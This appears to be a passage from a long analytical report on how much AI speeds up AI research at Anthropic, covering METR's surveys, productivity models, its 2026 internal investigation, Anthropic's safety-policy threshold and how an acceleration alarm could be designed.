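Surveys are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies, where a trial would disrupt work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much more valuable AI made their work. For one measure of value, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median reported gain was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question.

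The gain in speed from AI can differ from the gain in value because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she spends 30 hours on her main project, where AI makes no difference, and 10 on dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she reports a threefold gain in speed. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboards and spent all 40 hours on the project. If the dashboards are worth as much as 20 hours of project work, AI has raised the value of her week by only a quarter.

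Even the answers about value are probably too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may not be typical. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain.

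Changes over time might be more reliable than a single answer, because someone who always exaggerates by the same factor still gets the trend right. The median respondent remembered a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, reported a twofold gain for March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. The remembered figure could be too high, because METR's first trial was running in March 2025 and its developers believed that AI was helping them while it slowed them down. But the respondents did other kinds of work, so their memories could still be right.

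AI companies' own surveys have mostly been small. According to METR, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 employees about Claude Opus 4.5 and about Opus 4.6. In March 2026, it polled 130 people about Mythos Preview, and its engineers reported a fourfold gain. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but considers the overall claim plausible.

It is also unclear what a fourfold gain means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives one possible reading, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. An employee who answered the poll may have meant only that some tasks now take a quarter of the time. METR recommends that companies define the question more carefully and ask managers, who may be better than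 individual workers at judging how much their teams' output has increased.

Researchers can also estimate time savings from records of what people did with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed for the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR employees. Compared with the time the employees spent, the estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR presents the method as a way to find an upper limit on productivity gains. The method covers only work that people chose to give to Claude, some of which they would never have done by hand, and its accuracy depends on how well the AI judge estimates human working times.

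### Counting code

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The following April he said that well over 30 per cent of the code involved engineers accepting AI's suggestions. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. These figures may not be comparable, since accepting a suggested line is different from handing over a whole task.

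The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure uplift, the gain in productivity from using AI. An 80 per cent share could mean that people write as much as before and the total has grown fivefold, or that the total hasn't changed and people write a fifth as much, in which case the gain depends on what they do with the time saved. Redwood Research published a guess that even a 90 per cent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets them produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that this would mean code quality had fallen sharply at companies like Anthropic, even though good developers take responsibility for what they submit. But code can work perfectly and still add little value. METR's staff, for example, have used AI to build a tool they wouldn't have written by hand, which draws the connections between a project's tasks.

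The amount of code per person is more informative because it allows a comparison with the years before AI agents. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, tried to work out by how much. He is a researcher at METR, where some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His simplest model is

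research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If code output grows eightfold and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, which gives an uplift of 2.8.

This model fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the simple model. It would be close to zero if code and other work were like left and right shoes, and high if one could easily replace the other. Kwa repeated the calculation for different values, each time assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

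| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster, which frees many hours for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. The effects cancel almost exactly when code output grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's eightfold increase.

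The result is much more sensitive to β. The simple model gives an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 1.7 if they spent a quarter. A survey of how Anthropic's researchers divided their time in 2024 would therefore help more than a better estimate of σ.

The quality and length of the code matter too. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this would lower the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. The simple model gives a higher estimate of 3.2 if AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

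Kwa's assumption that researchers use their time well is the hardest to defend. The developers in the 2025 trial could ignore AI whenever it didn't help, but they used it anyway and lost time. Kwa thinks inexperience explains part of this result and would not apply to Anthropic's staff. He still accepts that people may write more code because coding with AI is fun, in which case some of the additional code is not a sign of faster research.

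### Rating and testing AI's work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides a leading AI company's work into six categories and more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each task. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the levels run from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works entirely on its own. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

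In August 2026 Claude worked at level 4 on 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

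These levels describe who does the work, not how much time AI saves. Suppose people need a tenth of their former time for the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads, half for the 64 per cent on which it collaborates, and the same time as before for the remaining 10 per cent. They would then finish the same work 2.2 times as fast. If collaboration saved only a fifth of the time, the speed-up would be 1.6. Most of the uncertainty therefore concerns the collaborative work at level 3, although the 26 per cent that Claude leads received more attention.

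Along with the index, Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute in a sample week in July, but about 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI carried out. This could mean that safety teams use AI agents more heavily than other teams. It could also mean that other teams use most of their compute to train large models, which makes safety's share of the total look small. Either way, the figures don't show whether safety research has sped up as much as capabilities research.

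Fixed tests are better suited to comparing models. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test has a clear goal and an automatic score, which many research problems lack, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Claude speeds up research by nearly as much.

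Anthropic has also tested Claude on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap could be closed between the stronger model's performance without good supervision and its higher performance when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 working hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This is good evidence that agents can find improvements on a measurable problem, but weaker evidence that they produce methods a company can use.

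To test research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken an unproductive detour while working with Claude. It asked different models what they would have done next, and another copy of Claude compared their suggestions with the human choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 per cent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test is better evidence of improvement from one model to the next than of whether Claude has better judgement than researchers.

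OpenAI's records of real research tasks are closer to everyday work, but how much time its agents save depends on what happens when they fail. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour instructing an agent and checking its work, then does the task by hand if the agent has failed. At the October success rate of 35 per cent, a six-hour task takes 4.4 hours on average, which makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast. At the March rate of 13 per cent, it takes 5.7 hours, barely less than doing it by hand. If instructing and checking the agent takes two hours instead, even the October rate saves almost no time.

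### From faster tasks to faster progress

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. The rule, known as Amdahl's law, comes from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If half of the work becomes ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

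Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers can change it. In Kwa's simple model, making half of the work ten times as fast gives an uplift of 3.2, because the additional code has some value of its own. The strictest version of Amdahl's law assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and that researchers write only useful code. If half of their work were coding, they could then at most double the amount of code they write. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much, which rules out this version. Either the additional code has some value or much of it contributes nothing.

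Scarce compute for experiments reduces the gain further. To estimate by how much, Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of AI research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Combined with Amdahl's law, the formula gives these results:

| Share of work made ten times as fast | Speed-up in labour | Speed-up in research with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
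| 75% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.5 |

The exponents are rough estimates, and if compute matters more than Greenblatt assumes, labour has even less effect. His formula can still explain why Anthropic's figures appear to conflict. In April 2026 the company said that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress, even though its engineers were writing several times as much code as before. The formula converts Kwa's uplift of 2.8 into only a 1.8-fold speedup in research, and a doubling would require an uplift of 3.5.

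However, compute can't explain the whole difference between surveys and managers' estimates. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the staff survey for Opus 4.6 found a median gain of 100 per cent. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models made the company's work only 15 to 20 per cent faster overall, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier. By Greenblatt's formula, that overall gain implies an uplift of 1.3 to 1.4 for researchers, compared with 2 in the survey. The employees may have overestimated their gains, Amodei may have been too cautious, or the survey may have described speed on tasks of little value.

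More compute speeds up research even if AI contributes nothing. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which alone would raise total research input about 1.6-fold. If compute grew eightfold in two years and researchers' uplift from AI reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as large, but AI alone would only have doubled it.

### Which results would change forecasters' minds

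METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a 2025 survey on automated AI research, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events, estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent.

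METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 per cent. By the same calculation used earlier for surges of investment, the superforecasters gave such a result a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Success on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, would not have persuaded either group, because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027.

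The groups disagreed more about what it would mean if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The expert forecasters would then consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe were also divided, with some expecting rapid automation of AI research and others an early plateau. New data might not settle their disagreement, because they had different ideas of how AI research works.

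Even when the experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration, they disagreed widely about its consequences. METR asked them about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. There were only 18 participants, and their answers to several questions differed by factors of a thousand or more, so a few different recruits could have changed the medians considerably.

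## What did the 2026 investigation inside Anthropic establish?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's models were improving faster, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon end it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with research was probably the main reason. METR saw no major bottleneck ahead. Its evidence for the speed-up is much better than its evidence for the cause or for what will happen next.

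### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR much of the information that outsiders usually lack about how much compute goes into a model and where its improvements come from. According to METR's summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, this included test scores for unreleased models, training compute in different areas, and the efficiency of the company's algorithms, data and chips. METR also received headcounts, records of which staff had produced which advances, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It interviewed key employees about 15 times. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the speed-up met METR's staff frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis.

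The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence.

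### About twice the old pace

METR measured the speed-up on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the statistical interval because METR also had doubts about the index and the baseline. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team disagreed on some points.

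Data from unreleased models helped METR tell a lasting speed-up from a one-off jump, such as the one Mythos Preview may have brought in spring 2026. Each later model makes the two easier to tell apart, so the newest models, which are often unreleased, are the most informative.

Anthropic had trained three such models by the time METR finished. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) gives Model 4 an AECI score of 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, both of which Anthropic had released. At 15 points a year, gaining the 4.1 points that separate Model 4 from Opus 5.5 would take more than three months.

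The system card for another released model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae explains. Analysts who include such models need to date all models consistently, because companies finish training a model some time before they release it. If training ended two months before release, and an analyst dated older models by release but newer ones by the end of training, a gain that took 14 months would seem to have taken 12. This would overstate the new pace by a sixth.

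### Reasons for a higher or lower figure

METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, lists ways METR might have erred in each direction. METR may have overstated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes of progress other than AI, to the index's focus on checkable tasks, or to reasons why Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. It may have understated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen further, or to the effect of automating more research. METR also noted that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

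A slow baseline exaggerates a later speedup. If Anthropic's normal pace in the example was 19 points a year, and temporary problems had held it down to 15, then 28.5 points would be only 1.5 times the normal pace. Naam's objection that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals is similar, because a company that starts behind can copy improvements that others have found.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI gives this objection some support. OpenAI also uses AI agents heavily in its research, but its internal index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only slightly faster than the industry's best models had improved since 2024. If AI agents were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI's index should have risen more. However, the two companies' indexes may use different tests, and OpenAI interrupted some of its training in 2026. This is a reason not to extend METR's estimate to the whole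 industry, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong for Anthropic.

The Associated Press reports in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026) that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Suppose half of a model's useful abilities can be graded this way and improve 1.9 times as fast as before, while the other half improve at their old pace. If both halves count equally, overall useful ability improves only 1.45 times as fast.

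However, a one-year average can understate the current pace if the pace is still rising. If the index rose at an annual rate of 24 points for six months and 33 points for the next six, the average would be 28.5, but the current pace would be 2.2 times the old one. METR's evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further is therefore a reason to take the upper part of its range seriously.

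### Narrowing down the causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it could check this against Anthropic's own compute figures. Training compute may still have contributed a large part of the overall progress.

The other causes then had to speed up by more than progress as a whole. Suppose compute normally supplies half of all progress. If that half keeps its old pace, the other half has to run 2.8 times as fast for the total to reach 1.9:

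0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9

METR gave similar reasons for thinking a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on compute, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably to produce one.

Excluding training compute still leaves the compute used to run experiments and AI agents. If Anthropic had given its agents ten times as many chips without improving the agents themselves, they could have produced more research, but the added chips would have been an essential part of the cause. METR's data on agent spending can help show how much of AI's contribution came from better models and how much from running more of them.

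Hiring, better data and research breakthroughs could also explain an acceleration. The research staff might have started to grow faster, new employees might have been unusually productive, or models might have begun to learn more from the same amount of training. A breakthrough might appear as a sudden gain that the company could trace to a few people. METR had figures on headcount, data efficiency and individual contributions, so it could examine all three explanations. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution grew over time.

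If the new pace stayed roughly constant, the other causes must have weakened while AI's contribution grew. For example, if AI supplied half of the extra 13.5 points a year at the end of 2025 and 80 per cent in October 2026, its contribution grew from 6.75 to 10.8 points a year, while the other causes' contribution fell from 6.75 to 2.7. This can happen when a breakthrough leads to many quick improvements and researchers gradually use them up. If the other causes had kept their effect, the total pace would have risen to 32.55 points a year. A precise attribution therefore needs monthly evidence of each cause's contribution, as well as the change in the total.

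### What the 80 per cent figure means

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. In the example, the pace rose by 13.5 points a year, from 15 to 28.5. If AI supplied 80 per cent of that increase, it added 10.8 points, and the pace without it would be 17.7 points a year.

But causes of growth often multiply each other's effects, and a share of the logarithm is then a more natural measure. AI would account for 80 per cent of the logarithm of 1.9, leaving the other causes to multiply the old pace by

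1.9^0.2 ≈ 1.14

Without AI, the pace would then be about 17.1 points a year. The 80 per cent could also refer to what AI would have added without the other causes. In that case, AI alone would have raised the pace from 15 to 25.8, and the other causes would have multiplied that by about 1.10 to reach 28.5. Without AI, the other causes would have raised the pace from 15 to only about 16.6.

The choice makes little difference for an acceleration of this size, but it matters more for larger ones. If the pace had risen fivefold, from 15 to 75 points a year, attributing 80 per cent of the added points to AI would leave 27 points a year without it, while attributing 80 per cent of the logarithm of the fivefold increase would leave only about 21.

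Uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it matters much more. METR's less precise conclusion is that AI is likely responsible for a majority of the acceleration, which could be little more than half. The table uses an old pace of 15 points a year and AI's share of the added points:

| Speed-up | AI's share | Pace with AI | Pace without AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
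| 1.3 | 50% | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 19.5 | 15.9 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 28.5 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | 80% | 45 | 21 |

AI's contribution ranges from about 2 points a year, which would help research modestly, to about 24, which would be more progress than Anthropic used to make altogether.

### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of AI's contribution. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain employees had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

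Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed grows with labour to the power of 0.55, allows a rough check. A twelvefold gain in labour would make research almost four times as fast with the same compute. But Anthropic's models improved only about twice as fast as before, and AI didn't cause all of that increase. If AI's contribution raised the pace from 17.7 to 28.5 points a year, the formula implies that labour grew only about 2.4-fold, on top of any help AI had given before October 2025.

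More careful estimates were lower even before the latest poll. When Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that the real speed-up in labour was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Its author also guessed that employees who had considered the question carefully believed the true figure was closer to 1.5 than to 4. The guess illustrates how far a quick poll can differ from a considered answer within the same company.

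METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. But the surveys are also consistent with a much smaller effect, if people overstate their gains or spend the time saved on less valuable work. The surveys therefore add little to the case for 80 per cent, which rests more on the evidence that Anthropic removed.

### No bottleneck in sight

METR looked for anything that could stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of major limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version.

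A company can foresee some of these limits a year ahead. It knows roughly how many chips it will receive and which data it has bought, but it can't predict as easily whether its researchers will keep finding better algorithms. METR's finding is therefore more convincing for compute than for ideas, at least if it was based on companies' plans for chips and data.

Even without a bottleneck, progress may not keep accelerating. The index could keep rising at a steady 28.5 points a year. METR warns only of a significant risk of faster acceleration, partly because it also found no strongly diminishing returns. So far, AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. According to the Associated Press, METR's understanding is that AI cannot yet, on its own, make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers nevertheless described "signs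 of life" that such contributions could come soon.

Some commentators drew stronger conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he lists ways this could fail to happen. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

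Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The share of research that Claude led rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If the starting point was 1 per cent, a straight line through these figures reaches 51 per cent the following February, while an S-shaped curve reaches 92 per cent. Neither projection allows for the possibility that the remaining tasks are harder to automate.

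### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

METR's findings mattered immediately because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company would reach if progress doubled for reasons that probably involve automated research. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. In May 2026, METR had agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

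METR's main objection was to a survey of how employees used Opus 4.6. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the argument considered only the full automation of research. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests since the model's release indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. It recommended better surveys and earlier indicators of AI progress.

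By August, Anthropic was much closer to the threshold. In its new risk report, the company acknowledged that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without it. Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement in the models.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because no available measurement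 is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The company's next estimates came from the system cards of new models. Together with METR's figures, they form this sequence:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | less than 2 |
| Private version of the same report | just below 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
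| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR's AECI estimate, November 2026 | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The lower figure in September doesn't mean that progress slowed, because Anthropic gave it as a minimum. The estimates also use different baselines. The August report compares research with AI to the same research without it, while METR's estimate of 1.9 compares progress after October 2025 to progress before. In the example, 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times the old pace of 15, but 1.6 times the 17.7 that Anthropic would have reached without AI.

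This difference matters because Anthropic's policy uses both comparisons. Its threshold requires progress to be twice the fastest earlier pace and twice what the company would expect without significant contributions from AI. With the example's numbers, METR's central estimates would fall slightly short of the first requirement and clearly short of the second. But the 1.9 estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be above two. The policy also applies when the company expects such an acceleration, so a company that sees its pace rising could reach the threshold before it measures a doubling.

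METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review published alongside its investigation, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. Cotra, whose colleagues at METR had carried out the investigation, read their report together with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

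Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for applying the policy, did not dispute this. He wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. According to ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood on its policy. Zinner records that Anthropic declared the threshold met later that month because of what it expected from future models. It therefore reached Cotra's conclusion without having to settle whether its current pace was slightly below or above two.

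### How much depends on trust in METR

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning about causes. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such important questions. It also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Another team might therefore have attributed more or less of the acceleration to AI based on the same data.

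McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports his reasons: the information is commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is strong for details of training methods, because publishing them could worsen the race that METR is worried about. It is weaker for figures such as research staff growth, which would help outsiders judge the 80 per cent estimate but give rivals little technical guidance. Naam also complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI on how its models perform in real work, so critics can't test its claims in the same way.

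METR also depends on the companies it evaluates. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Amodei had also named METR as a suitable evaluator to have long-term access to leading companies. Both give METR a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

It is unclear which result this would favour. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. But the finding suggested that the company had reached a danger threshold and had understated the acceleration in its public risk report, as METR stated openly. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That makes it less likely that the evaluators' expectations biased the result.

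If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders will be able to check part of the result by running their own tests to see whether the models' scores fit the faster trend. The evidence on causes would still be inside the company, so Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

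## How should an alarm be set, and who could check it?

METR needed 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data to form its view of what caused the company's acceleration. Nobody can run such an investigation continuously at every developer, so a practical alarm works in two stages. First, analysts follow public signs that are easy to track, such as capability indexes, spending and release dates, and ask for internal evidence when those signs change. Second, that evidence determines the response, because different causes call for different measures.

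### Reading the signs together

Capability may start to rise faster while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, as happened at Anthropic. Faulty tests may explain the change, and the easiest way to check is to give the same models new questions. If the faster rise persists, investigators need to know which improvements produced it and who found them. If AI agents found most of them, the company can cut the agents' compute or require people to approve their experiments. If a few researchers made a breakthrough, limits on agents would hardly slow progress, and the company would do better to test the resulting models for longer before using them.

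If training compute has started growing faster, governments could limit the size of training runs, and they can identify large data centres years before they are finished. If companies are hurrying mainly because of each other, a limit that applies to all of them will work better than one company's restraint.

Rising investment doesn't justify emergency measures while the capability trend is steady, but analysts should find out how much of the new computing power will go to research, and when. If much of it will go to research, evaluators may have a year or two to hire staff and write harder tests.

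Sometimes employees report large gains from AI while the company's models improve no faster than before. The employees may be overestimating the gains or spending the time they save on work of little value. But their experiments may also be waiting for chips. If so, a new data centre could speed up progress within months of opening, so the company should have stronger safeguards ready before it opens.

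### When to act

An alarm can lead to costly measures when progress isn't dangerous, which is a false alarm, or fail to lead to them when it is, which is a miss. Let p be the probability that progress is accelerating dangerously, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when

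p > F / (F + M)

M is how much worse the outcome would be without the measure if the danger is real, so it depends on how much the measure would help.

An unnecessary investigation does little harm. If it does 1 unit of harm and failing to hold a necessary one does 19, an investigation is worthwhile when p, the probability that action is necessary, is above 5 per cent. An unnecessary six-month halt to training does far more harm. If it does 30 units and failing to halt when necessary does 70, the threshold is 30 per cent.

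In the earlier example, a surge of investment raised the probability of acceleration from 20 to 27 per cent. Even if every acceleration were dangerous, the surge wouldn't change whether to investigate or halt, because 20 per cent already justifies an investigation and 27 per cent doesn't justify a halt. If the investigation then found evidence five times as likely with dangerous acceleration as without it, the probability would rise to 65 per cent, which would justify a halt.

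People who agree on the probability can still disagree about how bad a miss would be. Someone who fears that a miss could end in human extinction might put M at 7,000 instead of 70, which lowers the threshold for a halt to about 0.4 per cent. Someone who expects rivals to carry on might think that one company's halt would prevent little harm and put M at 10, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. More data on capabilities would not resolve this disagreement.

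### How long detection takes

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. Individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, so analysts wait until scores are two standard deviations, or 4 points, above the old trend. The gap grows by 15 points a year:

time to detection = 4 / 15 years ≈ 3.2 months

A smaller acceleration takes longer to detect. If the pace rose only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, the gap would take almost 11 months to reach 4 points, compared with about seven weeks if the pace tripled.

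Analysts can avoid more false alarms by waiting longer. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a single score has a 2.3 per cent chance of landing at least two standard deviations above an unchanged trend. With ten new scores a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 21 per cent. Requiring three standard deviations lowers that chance to about 1 per cent, but a doubling then takes almost five months to detect.

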